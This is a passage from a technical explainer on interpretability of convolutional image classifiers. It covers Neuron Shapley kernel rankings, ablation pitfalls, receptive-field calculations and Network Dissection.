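Here *N* is the set of all *n* kernels, and *V*(*S*) is the target score when only the kernels in *S* are intact. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as *S*, so the formula averages within each size and then across sizes. Adding kernel 3 changes the score only for sets without kernel 4, which are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. The score rises by 3 in each case, and the divisors are 1, 3, 3 and 3. The sum is 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and dividing by *n* = 4 gives 1.5.

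The argument for this rule is that no other way of dividing the whole score has all of these properties:

- A kernel that never changes the score, whatever other kernels are present, gets zero.
- Two kernels that are interchangeable in every set get equal values.
- If the target score is the sum of two others, each kernel's value is the sum of its values for those two.

The second property rules out the values 3 and 0 that integrated gradients assigned to kernels 3 and 4. The third property means that a kernel's value for accuracy over a set of images is the average of its values for the individual images.

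Strictly, the whole score here is the difference between the intact network's score and the score with every kernel removed. The distinction hardly matters with 1,000 classes, where a network without working kernels is right about 0.1% of the time. It matters more with two classes, where guessing can get half the answers right.

A Shapley value doesn't show why a kernel received its credit. If the score used the smaller of kernels 3 and 4 instead of the larger, their values would again be 1.5 each, but removing either kernel alone would now lower the score, which it doesn't do when the score uses the larger. To tell the two cases apart, we have to remove the kernels separately and then together.

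### How Neuron Shapley estimates the values

The formula needs the score for every set of kernels, and for Inception-v3 the number of sets has 5,183 digits. Neuron Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou's method, estimates the values with three shortcuts. It replaces each removed kernel's output with its mean over validation images and does not retrain the other weights.

The first shortcut is to sample random orders instead of using all of them. The program draws an order, starts with the full network, and removes the kernels one by one, recording each drop in the score. If the order for the toy network is 4, 2, 3, 1, the score starts at 8.2 and becomes 8.2, 4.2, 1.2 and 0 after each removal, so the drops are 0 for kernel 4, 4 for kernel 2, 3 for kernel 3 and 1.2 for kernel 1. Averaging each kernel's drops over many random orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

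The second is to stop early. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to ruin its accuracy, and later removals can hardly make it worse. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the program records zero for every remaining kernel in that order and skips more than 90% of the forward passes. (Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another.)

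The third comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting plays on the bad ones. Someone who wants the 100 most influential kernels doesn't need an exact value for the other 17,116. For each kernel, the program keeps a running average of the drops and an interval that probably contains the true value:

$$|\phi_i-\hat\phi_i|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma_i^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t_i-1)}$$

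where *t* is the number of drops sampled so far, σ̂² is their variance, *R* is the largest possible range (set to 1, or 100 percentage points of accuracy), and δ is the permitted chance of error. If the interval lies entirely above the current 100th-largest estimate, the kernel is almost certainly in the top 100. If it lies entirely below, the kernel is almost certainly out. The program keeps sampling only the kernels whose intervals contain the 100th-largest estimate, with a small tolerance, and finishes when there are none left.

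Ghorbani and Zou tested the bandit rule on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters. Ordinary sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter. This is consistent with the formula, whose second term alone needs about 86,000 samples to shrink to their tolerance of 0.0001 when δ = 0.05. The bandit rule needed 8.7% as many samples on average, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

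Even so, ranking the filters of Inception-v3 with Neuron Shapley took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. That is far more computation than conductance, the path-based gradient score from the previous section, needs. Conductance took Ghorbani and Zou 19 hours, which they describe as comparable, but they computed it separately for each filter. With the shortcut that Shrikumar and colleagues found, a single backward pass at each step scores every filter at once, so Ghorbani and Zou's 100 images and 50 steps would need 5,000 passes instead of the 46 million they counted.

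Neuron Shapley also handles redundancy less well than the toy network suggests. Suppose, to simplify, that a network works until 10% of its kernels have been removed and then fails completely. A kernel with no substitute, whose removal always lowers accuracy by *d*, gets credit whenever it falls in the first tenth of the removal order, so its value is 0.1*d*. A kernel with one perfect substitute gets credit only if both fall in the first tenth and the substitute is removed first. That happens in 0.5% of orders, so its value is 0.005*d*, a twentieth as much. The gap arises because the target score is accuracy, which collapses long before most redundant pairs have lost both members. In practice, Neuron Shapley mainly finds kernels that a nearly complete network needs.

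### What Neuron Shapley found

Ghorbani and Zou ranked Inception-v3's 17,216 filters using half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, then removed the top-ranked filters and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell from 74% to 38% without the top 10 filters, to 8% without the top 20, and to chance without the top 30. Removing 20 random filters didn't change accuracy. Most of the top 100 were in the early layers, where the highest-ranked filters responded to properties such as white against black or vertical stripes.

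For class-specific rankings, Ghorbani and Zou used the recall of one class as the target score. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, so that the list would contain filters particular to the class. For each of the four classes they reported (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recall but left overall accuracy intact. One critical filter for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. One for dumbbells responded to people with bare arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

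The table compares Neuron Shapley with conductance on four tasks.

| Task | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before Inception-v3 falls to chance | 30 | About 60 |
| Carousel accuracy after removing the top 10, then the top 20 | 20%, 8% | 64%, 40% |
| Accuracy of a face model on a balanced test set after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters to remove to stop an attack, and accuracy left on normal images (74% before) | 16, 67% | 20, 53.2% |

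The comparison favours Neuron Shapley because the test uses the same measure as its ranking, the change in accuracy when filters' outputs are fixed at their mean. Conductance measures something else. Single ablation is a closer comparison because it uses the same replacement and target score, but Neuron Shapley also beat it on the four classes. This may be partly because the measurements are coarse. Each class had 25 images for ranking, so recall can change only in steps of 4 percentage points, and removing one filter from an intact network often won't change it at all. Removing the same filter after several hundred others is more likely to make the network misclassify an image.

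The face model in the table is the biased one mentioned earlier, a SqueezeNet trained on photographs of celebrities to classify gender. Ghorbani and Zou computed each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of black women, white women, black men and white men, then removed the filters with the most negative values. On images not used for the ranking, accuracy for black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Conductance produced a smaller gain and required 105 removals, far more than Neuron Shapley.

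In the last task, an attacker changes each image imperceptibly so that Inception-v3 assigns it to a random wrong class. The target score was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on normal images. Removing the top 16 filters cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but only for attacks computed against the original network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design new attacks.

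In the same network and with the same method, the filters' values for this target had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for ordinary accuracy.

### Do selective kernels matter most?

The dispute between Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, which came up earlier as an example of how the target score changes a ranking, also turned on how each group designed its ablations. Morcos and colleagues defined a kernel's class selectivity as

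$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where μ_max is the kernel's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation on all the other classes. A kernel that averages 9 on zebras and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set one unit at a time to zero in three networks and recorded the change in test loss.

In a small network without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage from ablation was 0.095. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective kernels did no more damage than removing others. The negative correlation mentioned earlier came from an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Selectivity rises with depth and damage from ablation falls, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated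 within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues separated the layers, nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early ones, and the later layers showed no relationship.

Zhou and colleagues removed individual kernels from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured how much accuracy each class lost. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet they had trained on 365 kinds of places, more than half of the kernels reduced at least one class's accuracy by over 10 percentage points when removed, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

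The worst-affected of 365 classes is bound to show some damage whatever one removes, so the result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues mixed the layer's channels into random combinations, zeroed one combination, and then reversed the mixing. Removing a real kernel harmed its worst class more than removing a random combination did, so the damage is at least partly specific to individual kernels.

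They also tested whether a kernel's properties can predict which class loses the most accuracy when the kernel is removed. A simple classifier, trained on the kernels of three AlexNets and tested on those of two others, identified that class correctly about 38% of the time from selectivity alone, which is a good result with 365 classes to choose from. Selectivity therefore helps predict which class will be most affected, even though it is a poor predictor of the loss of overall accuracy.

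In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of places. For each class, they zeroed each kernel alone and ranked the kernels by how much accuracy fell on training images. They then removed groups of kernels and measured accuracy on separate validation images. Accuracy here means how often the network correctly tells one class from all the others, for which guessing gives 50%.

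| Kernels removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most damaging for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most damaging | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. Removing a class's top 20 kernels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The last row of the table combines two kinds of test. Twenty kernels are nearly enough to separate ski resorts from everything else, but a network with only those 20 is almost useless as a general classifier.

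Bau and colleagues also labelled each kernel with the visual concept that best matched the regions where it was active. The four kernels whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They chose these kernels by damage and looked up the concepts afterwards, rather than choosing kernels that match snow and testing whether the network could still recognise ski resorts without them.

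In a second experiment, on a network that generates pictures of churches, the units to remove were chosen by concept. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% and left the buildings in place. This is good evidence that those units help draw trees, but the result does not apply directly to classifiers, because a classifier's units respond to an image instead of producing it.

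More recent experiments test whether the location of a channel's response predicts its influence. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each channel and ranks the channels by how much of the reconstruction's energy falls within a chosen region, here the tail of one Birman cat. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability for the Birman class was 0.61 if the tail-focused channels were removed first, 0.83 if the order was random, and 0.88 if the tail-focused channels were removed last. Location therefore predicted influence to some extent, and a ranking from one photograph worked on others of the same breed. But the average probability was still 0.61 without the 70% of channels most focused on the tail, so the network must have had plenty of other evidence for the class. *ChannelExplorer*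 (2025), which introduces a tool for viewing feature maps, reports that removing channels active mostly around the image border gave accuracy comparable to that of standard pruning methods.

*Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) reverses ablation by silencing all the weights into the final output except those from one filter, which shows what that filter can do alone. In VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100, each filter mainly recognised a small group of labels and added a little noise to the rest. One filter in the seventh layer had five such groups, with seven, five, three, one and one labels. Such a filter could be important for several classes even if it scored low on selectivity for any single one.

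### What a large drop shows

Removing a kernel in an early layer can cause a large drop because everything after it depends on its output. In all three of Morcos and colleagues' networks, ablations did more damage in early layers than in later ones. If a first-layer kernel supplies the edges from which later layers build every shape, removing it will ruin the recognition of zebras even though the kernel isn't specific to them.

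Checking the other classes helps to separate the two cases. Bau and colleagues' 20 ski-resort kernels pass this check, since removing them lowered accuracy over all classes by only 0.7 points. The 2% of ResNet-50's channels that Melander and colleagues removed to suppress the black widow spider class also pass. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that a single network contained units important for most classes, units important only for particular classes, and units that made no difference.

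The replacement itself can also do damage, which is a harder problem. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried about the input, from spoofing, the addition of false information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one, or put the network into a state that never occurred in training. An ordinary ablation score includes both effects, but only deletion measures what the component was contributing.

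Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a randomly drawn replacement does the average damage of many constants, none of which does less than the best one. Any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

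Li and Janson compared the ablation methods on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, using a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and other large blocks of a transformer, so the percentages may be quite different for kernels. Optimal ablation also requires a measure of damage with a lower limit, such as the distance between the old and new predictions. If damage were measured by the drop in a single class's logit, one could keep finding constants that raise the logit, and the "least damaging" replacement would be meaningless.

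Convolutional networks show signs of the same problem. Losing 20 random filters doesn't affect Inception-v3, but losing about 1,700 makes it useless. Yet when Bau and colleagues removed 96% of the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the network still recognised most ski resorts. Their task was easier, but there were also few later layers in which unfamiliar activations could cause further errors.

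An experiment with dropout gives some idea of how much unfamiliarity matters. Dropout silences random filters during training, so the network learns to work without some of them. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with half of its filters silenced at each step, and it could lose almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, before its accuracy suffered. They attribute this to greater redundancy, although familiarity with missing filters probably helped too. Yet removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its performance. A network trained with half of its filters missing should cope with losing 30, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain the collapse. A kernel's high rank is most convincing when it holds under several replacement values.

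Even when an accuracy drop comes entirely from lost information, it shows a kernel's importance only to the network as it stands, without retraining. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, studied this with single weights, which are much smaller than kernels. After they removed the largest 10% of a network's weights and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10 to 20% below its original level. When they split that 10% into narrower bands and removed one band at a time, removing a band around the largest 0.1% caused lasting damage, but the network recovered almost completely from losing any of the others.

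## How much of the image one feature-map cell can see

After ranking the kernels, the next step is to find which part of the image produced an influential kernel's response. An activation's position in the feature map gives a rough location. Only pixels inside a cell's receptive field can affect its value, but in a late layer that field can cover most of the image, and the cell's position doesn't show which of those pixels made the value large.

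### Deriving the theoretical field

The theoretical receptive field follows from the kernel widths and strides alone. Let *r* be the width in pixels of one cell's field, and *j* the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. In the image itself both are 1. A kernel *k* cells wide covers *k* neighbouring cells of the layer below. The first of them accounts for the old field width, and each of the other *k* − 1 reaches one spacing further, so for layer *l*

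$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,j_{l-1},\qquad j_l=j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

where *s* is the stride. Pooling layers, which replace a small block of cells with its maximum or average, obey the same rule. A ReLU works on one cell at a time, so it has *k* = 1 and changes nothing.

A third recursion locates the field. If the first pixel is at coordinate 0 and *c* is the centre of the first cell's field, then

$$c_l=c_{l-1}+\Big(\frac{k_l-1}{2}-p_l\Big)\,j_{l-1},\qquad c_0=0$$

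where *p* is the padding on the left. Cell number *u*, counting from 0, has its centre at *c* + *uj*. Padding shifts the field without changing its width. The vertical direction works the same way. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive equivalent formulas by working backwards from the output.

In VGG-16, all convolutions are 3 × 3 with a stride of 1 and padding of 1, and a 2 × 2 pooling layer with a stride of 2 follows each of the five blocks. The first convolution gives a receptive field of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels, and the second gives 5. Pooling gives 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 and doubles the spacing between neighboring cells to 2 pixels, so each convolution in the next block adds 4 pixels instead of 2. In the last block, each convolution adds 32.

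| Layer | Field width (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) | Feature map, for a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 1, then pooling | 5, then 6 | 1, then 2 | 224, then 112 |
| End of block 2, then pooling | 14, then 16 | 2, then 4 | 112, then 56 |
| End of block 3, then pooling | 40, then 44 | 4, then 8 | 56, then 28 |
| End of block 4, then pooling | 92, then 100 | 8, then 16 | 28, then 14 |
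| Last convolution | 196 | 16 | 14 |

(Araujo and colleagues list VGG-16 at 212 pixels with a spacing of 32, because they include the fifth pooling layer.)

The padded convolutions don't shift the centre of a cell's field, but the four pooling layers before the last block shift it by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 pixels. The cells of the last feature map are therefore centred at 7.5, 23.5 and so on up to 215.5, the middles of fourteen 16-pixel blocks. But each field is 196 pixels wide, so neighbouring fields share 180 columns of pixels, and a pixel in the middle of the image lies in the fields of 144 of the 196 cells.

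When a network has several branches that rejoin, the branch with the widest receptive field determines the field of the combined output, provided the branches' fields have the same spacing and centres. Araujo and colleagues give a field of 483 pixels for the last layer of one version of ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3. These fields are wider than the photographs the networks normally process, so the theoretical field at that depth doesn't exclude any part of the image.

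### Enlarging a feature map

To show where a kernel is active, researchers usually enlarge its feature map to the size of the photograph and overlay the two. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this means enlarging a 14 × 14 grid by a factor of 16 in each direction.

The usual way to enlarge the map is bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. Suppose two neighbouring cells with centres at 7.5 and 23.5 have activations of 0 and 8, and the rows above and below have the same values. The enlarged map then has the value 2 a quarter of the way from the first centre to the second, 4 halfway, and 6 three quarters of the way. All 50,176 pixels of the enlarged map are calculated from the network's 196 activations, so interpolation removes the visible blocks but adds no information about the image.

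The smoothness of the enlarged map can be misleading. Interpolation spreads a cell's value as far as the neighbouring centres, so a single active cell surrounded by zeros becomes a soft spot about 32 pixels wide. This width depends on the spacing of the cells, not on the 196-pixel receptive field. Even if the spot falls on a dog's ear, the activation may have come partly from the collar or the grass. Thresholding the enlarged map to outline a region, a common next step, sharpens the spot's edge but has the same problem.

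Some resizing settings introduce a smaller error by putting the corner cells exactly at the corners of the image. In VGG-16, the receptive fields of those cells are centred 7.5 pixels in from the nearest sides, so these settings shift the map outwards by up to that amount.

### The effective receptive field

Luo and colleagues define a cell's effective receptive field as the part of its theoretical receptive field that has a non-negligible influence on it. They measure each pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel.

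One backward pass computes how sensitive a feature-map cell is to each pixel in the image. The pass starts at the cell's layer, with the gradient set to 1 at that cell and 0 at every other, rather than from the output error as in training. It produces one gradient for each pixel and colour channel. In a network with ReLUs, these gradients depend on the image, so Luo and colleagues average them over many inputs.

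The influence is largest in the centre because more routes connect the central pixels to the cell. Take a single row of pixels and a stack of layers whose kernels are three cells wide, with every weight equal to 1 and no ReLUs. The gradients after one, two and three layers are

- 1, 1, 1
- 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
- 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

With three layers, seven routes lead from the central pixel to the cell and only one from each outermost pixel. Each route consists of one step per layer, and each step goes left, straight down or right. The pixel where a route ends is the sum of its steps, so the central limit theorem applies, and the number of routes approaches a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve as layers accumulate. For *n* layers of kernels *k* cells wide, its standard deviation is

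$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The standard deviation of the effective field grows with the square root of the depth *n*, while the theoretical width, *n*(*k* − 1) + 1, grows linearly with depth. With *k* = 3, six layers give a standard deviation of 2 pixels and a theoretical width of 13. If we count two standard deviations either side of the centre, the effective field is 8 pixels wide, or 62% of the theoretical width. The share falls to 33% (16/49) with 24 layers and 17% (32/193) with 96. In two dimensions, 17% of the width is less than 3% of the area.

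Real kernels have unequal weights, many of them negative. Luo and colleagues extend the argument to random weights with a mean of zero. The average gradient is then zero at every pixel, but its variance spreads from layer to layer just as the route counts do, so the typical size of the gradient still decreases with distance from the centre like a Gaussian. Under some simplifying assumptions, a ReLU only scales the variance by a constant. In untrained networks, the effective width grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5, and its share of the theoretical width changed as depth to the power −0.43, close to the predicted −0.5.

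They also found that downsampling widens the effective field, as do dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the inputs a kernel covers. Skip connections narrow it, presumably because many paths through the network then bypass the convolutions and don't spread to neighboring positions.

Training widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network with 16 residual blocks (groups of layers with a skip connection around them) to label every part of a street scene. The theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards, which is still only about 7% of the theoretical field's area. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the 32-pixel images. The effective field did not fill the image before training, but it grew considerably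 with training.

The square-root rule fits trained networks poorly. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fitted Gaussians to the effective fields for the central cell of the last 7 × 7 feature maps in networks trained on ImageNet. Their versions of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have theoretical fields of 427, 971 and 1,451 pixels, but the horizontal standard deviations were 65, 60 and 61, so tripling the depth didn't widen the effective field.

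The effective field is narrow relative to the theoretical field of 1,451 pixels, but it still covers much of a 224-pixel photograph. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 60 pixels gives a pixel at the middle of the image's edge about 18% of the influence of the central pixel.

Kim and colleagues also found a checkerboard inside the Gaussian, with strong and weak pixels side by side. It appears when a kernel with an odd width has a stride of 2. A kernel three cells wide covers cells 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6, so it uses cells 2 and 4 twice and cells 1, 3 and 5 once. A 1 × 1 kernel with a stride of 2 skips three of every four cells. A fine grid in a gradient map may therefore come from the network's design rather than the photograph.

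These experiments measure the receptive field of a typical cell in a layer. Kim and colleagues, for example, averaged over all the channels before taking the gradient. Setting the starting gradient to 1 only in one kernel's feature map would give that kernel's field, which could be wider or narrower than the layer's average.

### Measuring the field with occluders

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to a pixel. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered parts of the image instead. They studied two AlexNet networks, one trained to recognise places and the other on ImageNet.

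"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" searched 200,000 images for those that activated each kernel most. It then made about 5,000 copies of each selected image, each with an 11 × 11 patch of random pixels in a different place, with neighboring positions three pixels apart. The more the kernel's activation changed, the more it depended on the covered area. Plotting the change for every patch position gave a map for each image. Finally, the paper shifted the maps to center the location of the strongest activation, and averaged them.

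The table gives the widths of the fields in pixels, treating each field as a square.

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

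The measured field is nearly as wide as the theoretical one in the first pooling layer, but only 37% as wide in the last, where it covers about 14% of the area. The two networks were trained on different tasks and different photographs, yet their average field sizes differ by less than 2 pixels in every layer, which suggests that the design largely determines the average size. Field sizes vary much more in the late layers, presumably because some kernels respond to small patterns and others to large ones.

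Occlusion changes the image enough to disrupt a pattern, and it shows, as gradients do, that the effective field is a shrinking share of the theoretical one. But occlusion can miss pixels that matter only in combination. A kernel that responds to a whole face, for example, may hardly react when a small patch hides one eye. A patch of random pixels also adds edges that weren't in the photograph, much as an ablation can add false information. Zhou and colleagues chose the images with the highest activations, so the field sizes they measured describe each kernel at its most active and may not apply to an ordinary image.

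### Distortion at the borders

The receptive fields of cells near the edge of a feature map extend beyond the image. In VGG-16, the field of the top-left cell in the last convolutional layer runs from pixel −90 to pixel 105 both horizontally and vertically, so 71% of its area lies outside the image. Only the four central cells of the 14 × 14 map have fields that fit entirely inside it.

Padding fills the missing area with fresh zeros at every layer. In the later layers, those zeros mean that no kernel responded there. A black border around the photograph would be different, because it would pass through the kernels and their biases and could produce activations of its own.

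Padding can also create patterns. Suppose a kernel with weights (−1, 1) and no bias moves along a strip in which every value is 5. Inside the strip it gives −5 + 5 = 0. At the left end, where its first weight falls on a padded zero, it gives 0 + 5 = 5, which is a response to the edge between the image and the padding. Effects like this might explain some of the channels that *ChannelExplorer* found to be active mostly around the border. They also limit the rule that moving a pattern moves its activations, because the same pattern can produce different activations near the border.

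Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field influence it most, so padding has little effect on cells further from the border. Padding matters more for a corner cell, whose field is centred only 7.5 pixels from two edges. Bright spots along the border of an enlarged map are therefore somewhat suspect, since padding may have contributed to them.

Branches with different padding cause another problem. In a small example from Araujo and colleagues, one branch has padding and the other doesn't. One output cell depends on six inputs and the next on only five, and the centres of the two branches' fields drift apart, so a cell can't be matched to a single position in the image.

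### Networks with large kernels

Most of the networks discussed so far build up their receptive fields from small kernels, but more recent designs use much wider ones. *WBMM* (2026) traces the trend from the 7 × 7 kernels of ConvNeXt in 2022 to 31 × 31 in RepLKNet and 101 × 101 in PeLK. These kernels are depth-wise, so each works on a single input channel and needs far fewer weights.

The Gaussian formula shows why wide kernels are effective. A kernel 31 cells wide with equal weights has a standard deviation of √80, or about 9 cells. It takes 120 layers of kernels three cells wide to match that standard deviation, but only 15 to match the theoretical field. The real advantage is probably smaller, because trained large kernels don't weight their inputs equally. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), which introduced RepLKNet, reports that the 13 × 13 kernels it examined had their largest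 weights in the centre.

The same paper compared effective fields on 50 ImageNet photographs enlarged to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The table shows how large a rectangle around the centre must be, as a share of the image's area, to contain half or 99% of the total influence on the central cell.

| Network | Area with 50% of the influence | Area with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
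| RepLKNet, kernels up to 13 × 13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 31 × 31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

The difference is large, but the percentages are based on log-scaled gradients. According to its supplement, *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* discards negative gradients, adds up the rest as *g* for each pixel, and uses log₁₀(*g* + 1) as the pixel's influence. Totals of 99 and 9 become 2 and 1, so a pixel with eleven times the gradient counts only twice as much. This makes every field look wider. The formula is nearly linear for very small totals, so the distortion also depends on the overall size of a network's gradients, which could account for part of the gap between networks. Kim and colleagues also support the finding that extra layers add little, as does *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), which compared three depths of ResNet with large-kernel versions.

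A wider receptive field improves classification only modestly. In RepLKNet, enlarging the kernels from 3 × 3 to 13 × 13 raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 83.0%, and enlarging them further to 31 × 31 added less than 0.1 points. *PeLK* (2024) reports 81.6% with kernels up to either 51 or 101 cells wide, and 81.2% with kernels up to 151 wide. In *LSNet* (2025), a smaller network, accuracy levelled off at a kernel width of about 7. A wider field helps more with labelling every pixel of a scene, where RepLKNet's score was still rising at 31 × 31.

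Wang and Xi (2025), in *UniConvNet*, argue that the shape of the field matters as well as its width. They averaged the effective fields of several networks over 1,000 images and found that two large-kernel designs, SLaK and UniRepLKNet, had wide fields that no longer fell away smoothly from the centre. Their own network combines kernels of 7, 9 and 11 cells to keep the Gaussian shape. It reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.8% for a version with kernels of 27, 29 and 31 cells and almost the same number of weights. This result supports using smaller kernels in this design, but the evidence that shape matters comes mostly from comparing pictures of the fields of networks that also differ in many other ways.

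Wide, irregular receptive fields make it harder to locate the pixels that caused a kernel's response. The pixels near an active cell's centre are a reasonable first guess in a small-kernel network, but in a large-kernel network distant pixels can have almost as much influence, so the cell's position is a much weaker guide.

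## Finding the pixels that activate one kernel

An activation attribution map is an image-sized map showing which pixels raise or lower one kernel's activation. Computing it requires only the image and the layers up to and including the kernel's, so the map can't show whether the prediction depends on those pixels.

The simplest maps use only the activations. Gradient maps add an assumption about small changes to the pixels, and optimization methods add assumptions about what the relevant part of an image should look like.

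### Thresholding the feature map

Enlarging a kernel's feature map and keeping only the high values gives a rough outline of where the kernel is active. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) uses these outlines to name kernels. The method needs a trained network and a set of images in which every concept has a mask recording the pixels it covers. The concepts include objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The steps for each kernel are:

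1. Run every image through the network, collect the kernel's activations at all positions, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the masks by bilinear interpolation, placing each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field.
3. Keep the pixels at or above the threshold. These form the kernel's mask.
4. Compare the kernel's mask with the mask of every concept.

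With a 14 × 14 feature map, 0.5% is about one cell per image on average. Because one threshold is set for the whole dataset, many images can have no region. A threshold set separately for each image, such as half of its highest activation, would outline a region even in images where the kernel barely responded.

The size of the outline is less informative. Suppose an active cell is surrounded by zeros, cell centres are 16 pixels apart, and the threshold is 6. The enlarged map falls below the threshold 4 pixels from the cell's centre if the activation is 8, and 12 pixels from it if the activation is 24. The stronger activation makes the outline three times as wide, whatever the size of the pattern.

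The comparison in the last step uses intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}$$

where *M* is the mask of kernel *k*, *L* is the mask of concept *c*, the bars count pixels, and both sums run over the images. Suppose a kernel's mask covers 300 pixels of one photograph, a dog covers 600, and 200 pixels belong to both. The union is 700 pixels, so the IoU for this image is 200/700, or 0.29. In a second photograph the kernel's mask covers 100 pixels and there is no dog, which adds 0 to the intersection and 100 to the union. The score over both is 200/800 = 0.25.

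Bau and colleagues call a kernel a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest IoU. This cut-off is lenient, since two masks of equal size reach it when they share only 8% of their pixels, but it is still far above chance for small masks. If each mask covered a random 0.5% of the pixels, the expected IoU would be about 0.0025. The IoU is also lower for kernels that respond to only part of a labelled object. If a kernel's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and lies entirely on dogs, but dogs cover 5%, the IoU is only 0.1.

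Raters found the automatic names for AlexNet's kernels reasonable in late layers and poor in early ones. They looked at the image regions that most activated each kernel and judged whether a name described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only kernels for which raters had already accepted a human-written name (194 of 256 in the last layer).

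In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 feature maps of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, chosen so that a later layer could undo the mixing exactly. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This supports treating individual kernels as meaningful units, at least in that network. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of detectors, so the method may name fewer kernels in networks that use it.

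*CoSy* (2024) points out that the method needs images labelled pixel by pixel and can only choose from the concepts labelled in them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, acknowledges that a kernel scores badly if its concept is missing from the labels. Keeping only the best name for each kernel also hides polysemantic kernels, which respond to several unrelated patterns. For example, one kernel in GoogLeNet (the first Inception network) responded to both white ellipsoids and jets.

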